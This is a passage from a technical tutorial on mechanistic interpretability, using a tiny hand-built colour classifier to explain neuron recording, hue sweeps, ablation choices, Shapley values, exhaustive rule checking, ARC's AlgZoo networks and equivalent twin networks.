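
The region formulas cover the whole colour cube, but a classifier in use may receive colours from only a small part of it. If all its inputs are skin colours with R > G > B, for instance, the example network's B − R neuron is never on. Recording the hidden values for the colours in use shows which neurons are active for them, and switching a neuron off shows which labels depend on it.

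### Recording named colours

The simplest recording covers a short list of familiar colours. For each colour, it contains every hidden neuron's value multiplied by its output weight, so that the neurons can be compared.

Each of the six coloured corners of the RGB cube turns on one neuron, and black and white turn on none. Günther's other test colours are more ordinary:

| Colour | B − R | R − G | G − B | Score |
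|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (255, 120, 0) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Brown (139, 69, 19) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Light grey (169, 169, 169) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

Orange and brown use the same two neurons in similar proportions. Brown simply has less of both, so its label is less secure.

### Sweeping the hue

A hue sweep changes one property of the colour and holds the others fixed. With saturation and value both at 1, the colour travels along six edges of the cube, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. The example network's neurons respond as follows:

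| Hue | R − G | G − B | B − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 60° (red to yellow) | Falls from 1 to 0 | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 60° to 120° (yellow to green) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° to 180° (green to cyan) | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| 180° to 240° (cyan to blue) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 240° to 300° (blue to magenta) | Rises from 0 to 1 | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| 300° to 360° (magenta to red) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

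Each neuron's value, plotted against hue, forms a flat-topped hill that covers half the hue circle. The R − G hill is centred at 330°, a pink between magenta and red. Because the top is flat, naming the neuron after its strongest response would not pick out one colour.

At other settings, the hills keep their shape, but their height equals chroma, which is saturation times value. A sweep at saturation 0.3 and value 0.5 produces hills 0.15 high, and the network labels every colour in it "grey". Sweeping saturation too shows where the label changes. The change comes at a saturation of 0.2 when value is 1, and at 0.4 when value is 0.5.

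Vision researchers call these plots tuning curves. *Color-opponent mechanisms for local hue encoding in a hierarchical framework* (2017) applies the same sweep to a layered model of the primate visual system. Hue-selective neurons in the model's later layers have narrower curves than neurons in its early layers, and they give almost no response to the hue opposite their peak.

Recording each neuron's total before ReLU as well shows differences that ReLU hides. After ReLU, the R − G neuron gives 0 for yellow, green, cyan and blue. Before ReLU, the totals are 0 for yellow and blue but −1 for green and cyan, so green and cyan would have to change much more to turn the neuron on. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) class a neuron as opponent if some stimuli excite it and others inhibit it. By that definition,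 R − G is opponent before ReLU. They trained 2,490 image networks and found that the deeper ones with a narrow second layer learned a simple code of opposed channels in that layer. Training can therefore produce channel differences like those in the example network, at least in image networks of that shape.

### Plotting the hidden layer

With three hidden neurons, the hidden values for each colour can be treated as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Drawing each point in its input colour shows how the hidden layer rearranges the RGB cube. The neurons should be rescaled first, because otherwise neuron 3's axis is eight times as long as neuron 1's. If there are more than three neurons, they have to be plotted a few at a time.

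In the example network, at most two of the three hidden neurons are on at once, and their values never add up to more than 1. The colour cube therefore maps onto three flat triangles, which meet at the origin like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. One triangle holds the hues from red to yellow, another those from green to cyan, and the third those from blue to magenta. The remaining hues map onto the edges between the triangles. Yellow, green and every fully saturated, full-brightness hue between them map to the same point.

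The hidden layer maps the entire grey axis to the origin and near-greys to points close to it. No single plane can separate the two classes in the colour cube, but the output neuron separates them in the hidden space with the plane where the three hidden values add up to 0.2.

The plot also shows that the hidden layer maps yellow and green to the same point, so no change to the output weights could make this network tell them apart. The layer discards brightness too, because adding the same amount to all three channels leaves every hidden value unchanged.

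### A colour wheel in an autoencoder

The notebooks from Fraser and Wielopolski's project contain many plots of this kind. These networks reproduce colours rather than classifying them, so the plots have no label boundaries.

The network in *Experiment 1.2* has three inputs, 16 ReLU neurons, a middle layer of two numbers, another 16 neurons and three outputs. It was trained on 538 bright colours, all with a saturation of 1 and a value of 0.9 or 1. Their hues were one degree apart, with 91 hues from teal to blue left out. After 500 rounds of training, which took about a second, a plot of the two middle numbers showed a colour wheel with the hues in order and a gap between teal and blue. The order and the gap stayed the same between training runs, though the wheel's orientation varied.

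The code divides the two middle numbers by their combined length, which puts every colour on a circle whatever the network has learned. The project's index, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, acknowledges that the network needed "some help" from this step.

The order and the gap also have a simple explanation. At either brightness, the training hues form an unbroken arc from blue through red to teal. Because the network is continuous, it maps neighbouring colours to neighbouring points. If it also maps different hues to different points, the arc must lie along the circle in order, and its two ends can't meet. The plot is therefore evidence that the network separates the hues, but not that it has learned what lies between teal and blue.

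A position on a circle is given by one number, the angle, so that angle has to encode both hue and brightness. In three rows of printed values, darkening pure red from 1 to 0.9 moves its point 1.4° around the circle, and changing the darker red's hue by one degree moves it another 1.1° in the same direction. The plot looks tidy even though the network was still inaccurate when training stopped. Its mean squared error was 0.0162, a typical error of about 0.13 per channel, or 32 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

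### Switching off the R − G neuron

Recordings show when a neuron is active but not whether the answer depends on it. Ablation tests that by setting the neuron's output to zero and running the same colours again. Without R − G, the example network's score is

s = ReLU(B − R) + ReLU(G − B) − 0.2

Pure red and magenta now score −0.2, so the network classifies them as "grey", while yellow, green, cyan and blue still score 0.8 and remain "coloured". At full saturation and brightness, the hues that change to "grey" run from 288° through magenta and red to 12°.

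Paler and darker colours are more likely to change label, because their scores start lower. The score for Günther's orange falls from 0.80 to 0.27, and it keeps its label. The score for his brown falls from 0.27 to −0.004, and its label changes to "grey", although its hue is only 3° from the orange's. Over the whole colour cube, about 28% of colours change from "coloured" to "grey" and none change the other way. Switching off either of the other neurons changes the same share, because the network treats the three channel differences alike.

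It is best to report the effect on each kind of colour separately, because that total would not show that the losses are concentrated in magenta and red. For example, in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing one hidden unit from a small classifier of handwritten digits mainly damaged recognition of the digit 1, although the unit was no more important to overall accuracy than others.

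All these changes were predicted from the weights in advance, so the ablation is a good test of the reading. But the changes depend on the particular neurons as well as the chroma rule, since the twin network gives exactly the same scores and has the opposite ablation result.

### Deleting a dimension from an autoencoder

In September 2025, *Experiment 2.6* applied ablation to a related colour autoencoder with four numbers in its middle layer. The autoencoder, whose code is printed in full in *Experiment 2.3*, uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and again scales the middle layer to unit length. *Experiment 2.6* set all the weights into and out of the first of the four dimensions to zero, then measured how well the network reproduced 552,960 colours.

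| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest mean squared error | 0.0011 | 0.27 |
| Median | 0.000015 | 0.0031 |

Red and cyan were affected most, and red came out almost black. Lime green, purple, black, white and the greys were largely unaffected. Removing the dimension instead of zeroing its weights gave the same figures. The median probably understates the effect over the RGB cube, because the test colours were evenly spaced in hue, saturation and value. This spacing overrepresents dark and greyish colours, which had small errors.

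The notebook's prediction of which colours would be harmed was fairly safe because of how the network was trained. One penalty had pulled red towards the point (1, 0, 0, 0), and another had pulled vivid hues into the plane of the first two dimensions. With the hues spread around a circle in that plane, cyan naturally ends up opposite red. The result shows that training can place red on a chosen dimension and that deleting that dimension then removes red, but it doesn't show that a network would develop a red–cyan axis on its own.

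A later notebook, *Experiment 2.8*, tried to delete red without losing cyan. It dropped the penalty that kept vivid hues in a plane and added one that pushed colours away from the point opposite red. Before the deletion, this network was slightly more accurate than the previous one, with a largest error of 0.00048. Afterwards, the largest error was 0.74 and the median 0.044. Cyan was fine, but yellow and magenta were damaged and the mid-greys came out much too bright. The new penalty had pushed pinks, greys and greens onto red's side of the deleted dimension. Two networks can therefore be about equally accurate but respond very differently to the same ablation.

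Fraser and Wielopolski's published design solved this by keeping other colours off the dimension, so deleting the dimension removed only red. This result came from the most selective of 60 training runs. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the deletion. The R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.98 in the chosen run but averaged 0.86 over all 60, with a spread of 0.15.

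They also tested a gentler intervention, called suppression, which subtracts the red component only from colours on red's side of the dimension. In the network where deletion had damaged both red and cyan, suppression raised the error on red by 0.28 and left cyan intact. Switching off a ReLU neuron is one-sided in the same way. The R − G neuron is already at zero for green and cyan, so switching it off cannot affect them. Switching off a tanh neuron with the same weights would affect colours on both sides.

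### Zero, an average or something else

Zero is a natural replacement value for the R − G neuron, which is off for half the cube, including every grey. It is less natural elsewhere, such as in the two-neuron network for the orange class, where the first neuron outputs 4 for every grey. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about language models, where there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for an internal component.

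The usual alternative is the neuron's average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, setting a component to zero removes both its average level and its variation, while setting it to the average removes only the variation. Another method, resampling, uses the neuron's value for a different, randomly chosen input. The table compares these replacements for R − G in the example network:

| Replacement value | Pure red | Exact greys | Labels changed in the cube |
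|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grey | Grey | 28% |
| 0.167, the average over the cube | Grey | Grey | 24% |
| 0.333, the average over the bright hue sweep | Coloured | Coloured | 10% |
| Value for a random colour in the cube | Coloured 32% of the time | Coloured 32% of the time | 22% on average |

The two averages lead to opposite labels for red. Putting 0.167 into the score has the same effect as raising the output bias from −0.2 to −0.033. Red is still labelled grey, but about 71% of the network's original grey region becomes coloured, including many pale greens and blues. The larger average, 0.333, outweighs the bias on its own, so the network labels every colour "coloured", including black and white. Anyone who reports an average therefore has to say which colours went into it.

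The last column is misleading too. The replacement that changes the fewest labels leaves the network unable to recognise grey, because grey is only 10.4% of the cube. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines optimal ablation, which chooses the constant that harms performance least. Here, any constant above 0.2 is optimal if harm means the share of labels changed, but the cube average, 0.167, is optimal if harm means squared error in the score. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure of damage and the reference inputs as choices that affect ablation results and that researchers often leave unstated.

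No single replacement value does best in every published comparison. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in image classifiers, replacing activations with zero was significantly less damaging than replacing them with their average. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested language models by keeping only the components thought to produce a prediction and replacing all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that made the prediction less likely.

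Trying several replacement values for a hidden neuron's output takes almost no compute in a small colour classifier. The best starting point is zero for a ReLU neuron that is often off, and the neuron's average output over the RGB cube for one that is always on.

### Removing neurons in groups

Ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that matter, because another neuron may be enough to keep the label unchanged. For the orange (1, 0.5, 0), R − G and G − B each contribute 0.5 to the score. Ablating just one of them leaves a score of 0.3 and the label "coloured", so neither would seem to matter. Ablating both lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the label to "grey". *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares this to an orchestra, where the other string players can cover for one who is missing, but no one can cover for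 the whole section.

Removing another neuron can also undo an error caused by removing one. The two-neuron orange network correctly rejects yellow, with a score of 7 − 4 − 4 = −1. Without the second neuron, the score is 3 and the network labels yellow as orange. Without both neurons, the score is −4 and the network correctly rejects yellow again, but only because it now rejects every colour.

Shapley values, from game theory, combine the results of all possible removals. The calculation starts with every neuron off and switches them on one by one. A neuron's Shapley value is how much switching it on changes the result, averaged over all possible orders. For the orange above, with "coloured" counted as 1 and "grey" as 0, whichever of R − G and G − B comes on first changes the label, so each gets ½, and B − R gets 0. For pure red, R − G gets the full 1.

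In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single removals with Shapley values on a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves. Removing one neuron, with all 11 of its connections, made little difference, although it ranked as the most important of all by Shapley value. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut.

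In the example network, removing part of a neuron can also do more harm than removing all of it. Cutting only the weight from green into the rescaled R − G neuron leaves ReLU(R), which responds to brightness. The network then classifies every grey lighter than 0.2 as "coloured", whereas removing the whole neuron leaves all the greys correctly classified.

Three neurons can be switched on or off in only eight combinations, but the number doubles with each added neuron. A program can still test all 65,536 combinations of 16 neurons on a few thousand colours by storing each neuron's contribution once and adding up different subsets. Larger networks require sampling.

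In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used sampled Shapley values to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributed in digit classifiers with one hidden layer. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 that contributed most reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not. The penalty had concentrated the contributions in fewer neurons. In networks with about 50 hidden neurons trained without the penalty, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its contribution. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since it changes the size of a ReLU neuron's weights but not its contribution.

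## Testing the explanation against every colour

Switching neurons off tests predictions about a damaged network. Anyone who has worked out the chroma rule can also predict the intact network's label for any colour. A laptop can compare these predictions with the network's labels for all 16,777,216 8-bit RGB colours.

### The rule as a program

To run the comparison, someone has to write the explanation as a program that never consults the network. "Grey when the channels are nearly equal" is too vague to run, but "grey when chroma is at most 0.2" is precise enough. On the stored scale of 0 to 255, the threshold of 0.2 becomes 51, and so does the size of the network's output bias:

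```
def rule_says_coloured(r, g, b):
    return max(r, g, b) - min(r, g, b) > 51

def network_says_coloured(r, g, b):
    h1 = max(0, -0.5*r + 0.5*b)
    h2 = max(0, 2*r - 2*g)
    h3 = max(0, 4*g - 4*b)
    return 2*h1 + 0.5*h2 + 0.25*h3 - 51 > 0
```

A loop runs both functions on every colour and keeps four counts: colours both classify as grey, colours both classify as coloured, and the two kinds of disagreement. It should also save the colours on which they disagree, because their location often reveals the cause. A thin layer of errors all round the grey prism suggests a wrong threshold. Errors on one side of the prism suggest a misread neuron, and errors only among light colours suggest weights that don't quite add up to zero.

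For the example network, the region formulas already prove that there are no disagreements. The loop is still worth running because it can catch an algebra mistake or a mistyped weight.

The code uses stored values because rescaling them to the 0-to-1 range can introduce rounding errors. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.8 − 0.6 comes out slightly above 0.2, and 0.6 − 0.4 slightly below. The dusty pink (204, 153, 153) has a chroma of exactly 51, so the rule makes it grey, but on the 0-to-1 scale the same network gives it a tiny positive score and labels it "coloured". Rounding errors could produce a false disagreement on any of the 62,730 colours with a chroma of exactly 51. The code avoids this because its inputs are whole numbers and its weights are powers of two, which a computer handles exactly. Trained weights are rarely powers of two, so it helps to count colours with scores very close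 to zero separately.

The agreement figure also needs a baseline, because a program that labels every colour "coloured" matches the network on 89.5% of the cube. A chroma rule with the threshold at 50 instead of 51 matches it on 99.6% but mislabels 3.6% of the greys. Reporting agreement separately for the two classes shows both faults.

### Counting the greys by hand

The loop should find 1,763,836 greys, and a short calculation gives the same number without running anything.

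Suppose the smallest channel has the stored value m. The colour is grey if no channel exceeds m + 51. If m is at most 204, that leaves 52 possible values for each channel, or 52³ colours. From these we subtract the 51³ colours in which no channel equals m:

52³ − 51³ = 140,608 − 132,651 = 7,957

There are 205 values of m from 0 to 204, which gives 205 × 7,957 = 1,631,185 greys. If m is 205 or more, all three channels lie between 205 and 255, so they can't differ by more than 50. All 51³ = 132,651 of these colours are grey. The total is

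1,631,185 + 132,651 = 1,763,836

or 10.5% of the cube.

The same reasoning works for a continuous cube with a threshold of t. For each smallest value up to 1 − t, the greys form three square faces of side t, with an area of 3t². The colours above that form a small cube of volume t³ at the white corner. Together they have a volume of

3t²(1 − t) + t³ = 3t² − 2t³

For t = 0.2 this is 0.104. The 8-bit share is slightly higher because the colours exactly on the boundary all count as grey. Without them, the share would be 10.1%. If the loop's count were far from both figures, the most likely cause would be a scaling mistake.

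### One rounded weight

Trained weights are seldom exactly 1 and −1. Suppose the rescaled R − G neuron is really R − 0.9G, and someone rounds it to R − G when writing the explanation. The chroma rule is then wrong for some colours:

| Colour | Chroma | R − 0.9G neuron | G − B neuron | Score | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale peach (0.95, 0.85, 0.80) | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Coloured | Grey |
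| Dark brown (0.15, 0.05, 0) | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.05 | −0.045 | Grey | Grey |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | Grey | Grey |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | Coloured | Coloured |

The peach scores 0.235 − 0.2 = 0.035, so the network labels it "coloured". The brown has the same differences between its channels but much less green, and its label doesn't change. The altered neuron's weights add up to 0.1 instead of zero, so its value now depends partly on brightness.

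For every colour with R > G, the score is chroma + 0.1G − 0.2, so the boundary has moved inwards, and it has moved furthest for light colours. The change never lowers a score and never raises one by more than 0.1. Every disagreement is therefore a colour with a chroma between 0.1 and 0.2 that the rule classifies as grey and the network classifies as coloured.

A quick test could easily miss this, because all eight corners of the cube and all 256 exact greys still get the right label. The full loop would find the pale colours and record their locations, which would point to the missing tenth of G.

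### What random tests miss

If an explanation is wrong on a share p of all colours, n random tests miss every error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it is wrong on one colour in a million, or about 17 colours in the cube, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing them all. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes about three million tests. Checking the whole cube takes less than six times as many tests and finds every error.

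Even if the explanation were wrong for 1,729 colours, the number that activate the earlier neuron with a bias of −1.9, a test of 10,000 random colours would miss all of them about 36% of the time.

The trading firm Jane Street built a puzzle around an extreme case of this. It published a network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes text and outputs 0 for almost every input, so the explanation "it always outputs 0" would pass practically any random test but miss the network's purpose.

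A student named Alex began with the last two layers. All the weights were whole numbers, so someone had clearly designed the network by hand. The second-to-last layer held three copies of a 16-byte number, shifted by −1, 0 and 1 relative to a fixed target. For each byte v and its target x, the last layer computed

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The final bias was −15, so the output was positive only if all 16 bytes matched. Reading the weights showed what it would take to get a different answer, although Alex had never seen one.

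Finding a suitable input was harder. Alex simplified the network from about two million nodes to 75,000, but a solver still couldn't work backwards from the output. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times and guessed that the network was computing a hash, a value calculated from the text that is hard to reverse. He ran some text through the network and compared the second-to-last layer with several common hash functions, and only MD5 matched.

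That explanation was also wrong for text longer than 32 characters, for which the network didn't produce the correct MD5 hash. Alex traced the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the text's length incorrectly. There were only 55 possible lengths, so he could check how the network handled each one. The designers hadn't known about the bug.

The bug didn't help Alex solve the puzzle. The answer was a pair of English words, and he finally found it by trying many pairs and comparing their hashes with the target. An earlier search had failed because its list of the 10,000 most popular words was too short.

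### When there are too many inputs

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but the proof is long. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much shorter the proof becomes when it uses some knowledge of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, exactly the number of 8-bit RGB colours. They stopped at four numbers because the exhaustive proof would have taken too much computation for longer sequences.

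| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its separate paths and check each | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs take much less work, but they guarantee less. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case, and small unexplained errors in different parts of the network can add up. The example network's six region formulas avoid this trade-off because they are short yet leave nothing out, which makes them exact.

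A language model has too many possible inputs to list, and explanations of it are usually approximate. Researchers often replace part of the model with a network whose units, called features, are easier to label, and then interpret the replacement. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested such replacements on reworded sentences. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after each change, scoring the overlap so that 1 means no change. In the worst layer of GPT-2, an early language model, swapping one word for a synonym cut the overlap to 0.27, and rephrasing the whole sentence cut it to 0.05.

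The model may also process the new sentence differently, so the replacement isn't necessarily at fault. The single-word swaps changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore calculated guaranteed limits on how much the model and replacement could differ across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Retraining one replacement with this check in mind reduced its limit by about 90%, but they could still only guarantee that two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay the same.

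An image classifier falls between these extremes. In 2023 Stephen Casper set a challenge to recover the secret rule behind a network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* credits the solution to Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn. They found that the network compares each image with a particular picture of a 1 and with that picture's negative. Images that strongly resemble either one belong to one class, and all other images belong to the other.

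Written as a formula, this rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels. The two classes were about equal in size, so always giving the same answer would have matched only about half. The network was right on 95.6% of the test images, and its mistakes plausibly account for most of the mismatches. Casper confirmed that the rule was correct. Someone who had only the network could not have been sure of this, because a slightly wrong rule could also reach 96%.

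Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their claim that, of the 200 neurons in one layer, 48 detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing useful. They replaced each neuron's value with its value for another image that should have the same effect if this were true. Between 93% and 94% of the labels stayed the same.

In a companion challenge, the same two solvers explained how a small transformer produced its labels but did not recover the secret rule, arguing that the network had never learned it. A colour classifier trained on the chroma rule could also learn something slightly different, so the exhaustive loop should compare the explanation with the network's labels. Using the training labels would instead test whether the explanation describes the task.

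### AlgZoo

Agreement on every input still doesn't explain why a network gets its answers right. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, proposes a stricter standard and a set of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that are hard to explain by that standard.

For ARC, explaining a network's performance means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how this differs from testing. Suppose a rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC's kind of estimate would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep the estimate at 0 for every untested input until the weights gave a reason to change it. An ARC researcher later described the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what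 one has seen. A person need not be able to read the explanation, as long as an algorithm can use it.

ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The first compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. The second, surprise accounting, measures how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. Each yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone the other way adds one bit to the total. A result with a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the actual accuracy adds more. ARC calls the network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

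The exhaustive colour check explains very little by this measure. It can involve up to one bit of surprise for each of 16.8 million colours, while 16 parameters of 32 bits each can hold only 512 bits. The region formulas explain much more because a few facts about the weights account for all the labels.

ARC's most-studied networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, meaning they read the numbers one at a time and feed their hidden values back in at each step. The smallest has two hidden ReLU neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it must find the position of the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries on random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution.

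ARC first rescaled the neurons so that their input weights became 1 and −1. The difference between the two output scores is then linear in each of six regions, which are wedges around the origin of the x₀–x₁ plane:

difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with a₀ and a₁ both positive. In four wedges, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network's boundary is very slightly tilted away from the line.

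A slope error of one part in 2¹¹ turns a diagonal line by half that amount in radians. The error occurs at both ends of the line, so the two thin slivers together cover 1/2¹¹ of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. The random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, which makes the error rate

1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a few calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

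The surprise adds up as follows:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ was larger in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ nearly matched in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal, so ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation involved. It therefore regards the network as fully understood. The analysis also led to a perfect version of the network in which every weight is 1 or −1. After processing both numbers, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the same kind of comparison the colour network makes between channels.

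The next network takes three numbers as input, has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region separately would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to combine checks. Its estimate did about as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than before. It also hand-built an improved version that is 99.99% accurate.

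The third network reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, which puts it beyond this method. It is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out roughly what five of its neurons do. One holds the largest number read before the latest one, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others compare the latest number with a maximum that leaves out one earlier number. This helps with the task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

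But the trained network is different from that one. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of its own design. ARC also had no way to track the errors from its approximations. Because it has no estimate of the accuracy, ARC counts the explanation as incomplete. It has challenged others to produce one that is as good as sampling for the same amount of computing.

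*Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a comment on the post, gives a formula for four of the neurons that fits their values with an R² of 0.992. The commenter called this far from a complete explanation because the formula came from observed values and only partly from the weights. Another commenter found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt the accuracy, so the network can't be simplified by ignoring the awkward ones. Someone replied asking that commenter to turn the findings into an accuracy estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights.

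The example network has fewer parameters than ARC's 32-parameter network. More importantly, it applies its hidden layer only once to each colour. A recurrent network applies its hidden layer once for every number in a list, so the number of possible regions can grow exponentially with the list's length.

### Checking the steps

The chroma program finds a maximum and a minimum and subtracts them. The network does neither, so matching labels can't confirm those steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose axioms that test each step of an explanation. The explanation and the network must first be divided into the same number of steps, with a way to translate between the network's internal values and the explanation's terms. Four tests then apply to each step:

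| Test | The explanation's step starts from | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation's own earlier steps | The network's internal values after the step |
| Component equivalence | The network's values before the step | The network's internal values after the step |
| Prefix replaceability | The explanation's own earlier steps | The final answer, if the network continues from the explanation's result |
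| Component replaceability | The network's values before the step | The final answer, if the network continues from the explanation's result |

The prefix tests check for errors that build up across steps. Each step may be nearly right by itself while the whole chain no longer matches the network.

A suitable explanation for the example network has two steps. The first calculates the positive parts of B − R, R − G and G − B, and the second adds them and compares the total with 0.2. The translation multiplies each hidden value by its output weight. The explanation passes all four tests on every colour.

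These tests also reveal the rounded weight much sooner than comparing labels does. When the network uses R − 0.9G, the hidden value differs from the explanation's wherever R is above 0.9G and G is above 0. These colours fill about 55% of the cube, so a single random colour will more likely than not reveal the mistake. White and yellow kept their labels but also reveal it, because the neuron's value is 0.1 for both and the explanation gives 0.

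Palumbo and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of test support different explanations. They trained a small transformer to judge whether ten "this or that" conditions on five true-or-false variables can all hold at once, and it was 99.76% accurate. Its first layers parse the conditions, and 34 neurons then respond to particular combinations of the variables' values. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model outputs yes.

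They described the neurons in two ways. In the simple description, each neuron turns on if any setting from a fixed list works. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that a working setting turns a neuron down. The table gives the upper limit on each error rate, at 95% confidence:

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' on/off states wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final answer wrong | 0.29% | 1.28% |

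Someone who compared only the answers would choose the simple lists, although they describe the neurons much less accurately. One active neuron is enough for a yes, so mistakes about the others often don't change the answer.

The result of an internal test depends on what counts as a match. For the step that reads the conditions, the explanation matched the network on all 80,000 test examples when "A or B" counted as the same as "B or A". When the order also had to match, the upper limit on the error rate rose to 84.9%. The looser comparison is reasonable here because the order makes little difference to the later layers, but the choice has to be stated. In a colour classifier, comparing only which neurons are on would likewise be more lenient than comparing their values, and would miss the rounded weight for every colour with R > G.

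Even 80,000 matches out of 80,000 give only an upper limit of 0.0000374 on the error rate, which would allow about 630 wrong colours in the colour cube. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113, and again reported an upper limit, 0.000335, for a perfect match. That network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could have tested every one and reported an exact error count.

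## When several explanations fit the same network

Several explanations can match a network on all 16.8 million colours, for two reasons. Networks with different weights can give identical scores, so an explanation that is true of one network's neurons may be false of another's. People studying the same weights can also describe the neurons in different ways that all pass the tests.

### Harmless changes

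Many other sets of 16 numbers give the same scores as the example network. Its three neurons can be put in any of six orders, as long as each neuron's weights and bias move together. Rescaling a neuron also keeps the scores the same. The explanation stays the same in both cases, because each neuron keeps its plane, its on side and its effect on the score.

*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) lists three further changes that are possible when a network has spare neurons. A neuron with an output weight of zero can have any input weights. Two neurons that switch on at the same plane and on the same side can merge into one. A neuron whose input weights are all zero only adds a constant, which can move into the output bias. A person would normally remove these spare neurons before trying to explain the network.

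### The twin network

A less obvious change is to reverse the signs of all nine input weights in the example network and leave everything else alone. After rescaling, the score is

s = ReLU(R − B) + ReLU(G − R) + ReLU(B − G) − 0.2

This twin network is also built by hand for illustration. Its neurons have the same three planes as the originals, but each is on where its counterpart is off. The two networks still give every colour the same score.

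The proof uses a property of ReLU:

ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z

If z is positive, the right side is 0 + z. If z is negative, it is −z + z = 0. Both match the left side. Applying this to each neuron of the example network gives

ReLU(B − R) = ReLU(R − B) + (B − R)

ReLU(R − G) = ReLU(G − R) + (R − G)

ReLU(G − B) = ReLU(B − G) + (G − B)

The three left sides add up to the example network's score before the bias is added. The right sides add up to the twin's, plus (B − R) + (R − G) + (G − B), which is zero, so the scores are identical.

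Ablation distinguishes the two networks. Removing the R − G neuron makes the example network label red and magenta as grey. The twin has a G − R neuron on the same plane, and removing it makes the twin label green and cyan as grey instead.

| Plane | Example network's neuron | Corners that turn grey without it | Twin's neuron | Corners that turn grey without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = B | B − R | Cyan, blue | R − B | Red, yellow |
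| R = G | R − G | Red, magenta | G − R | Green, cyan |
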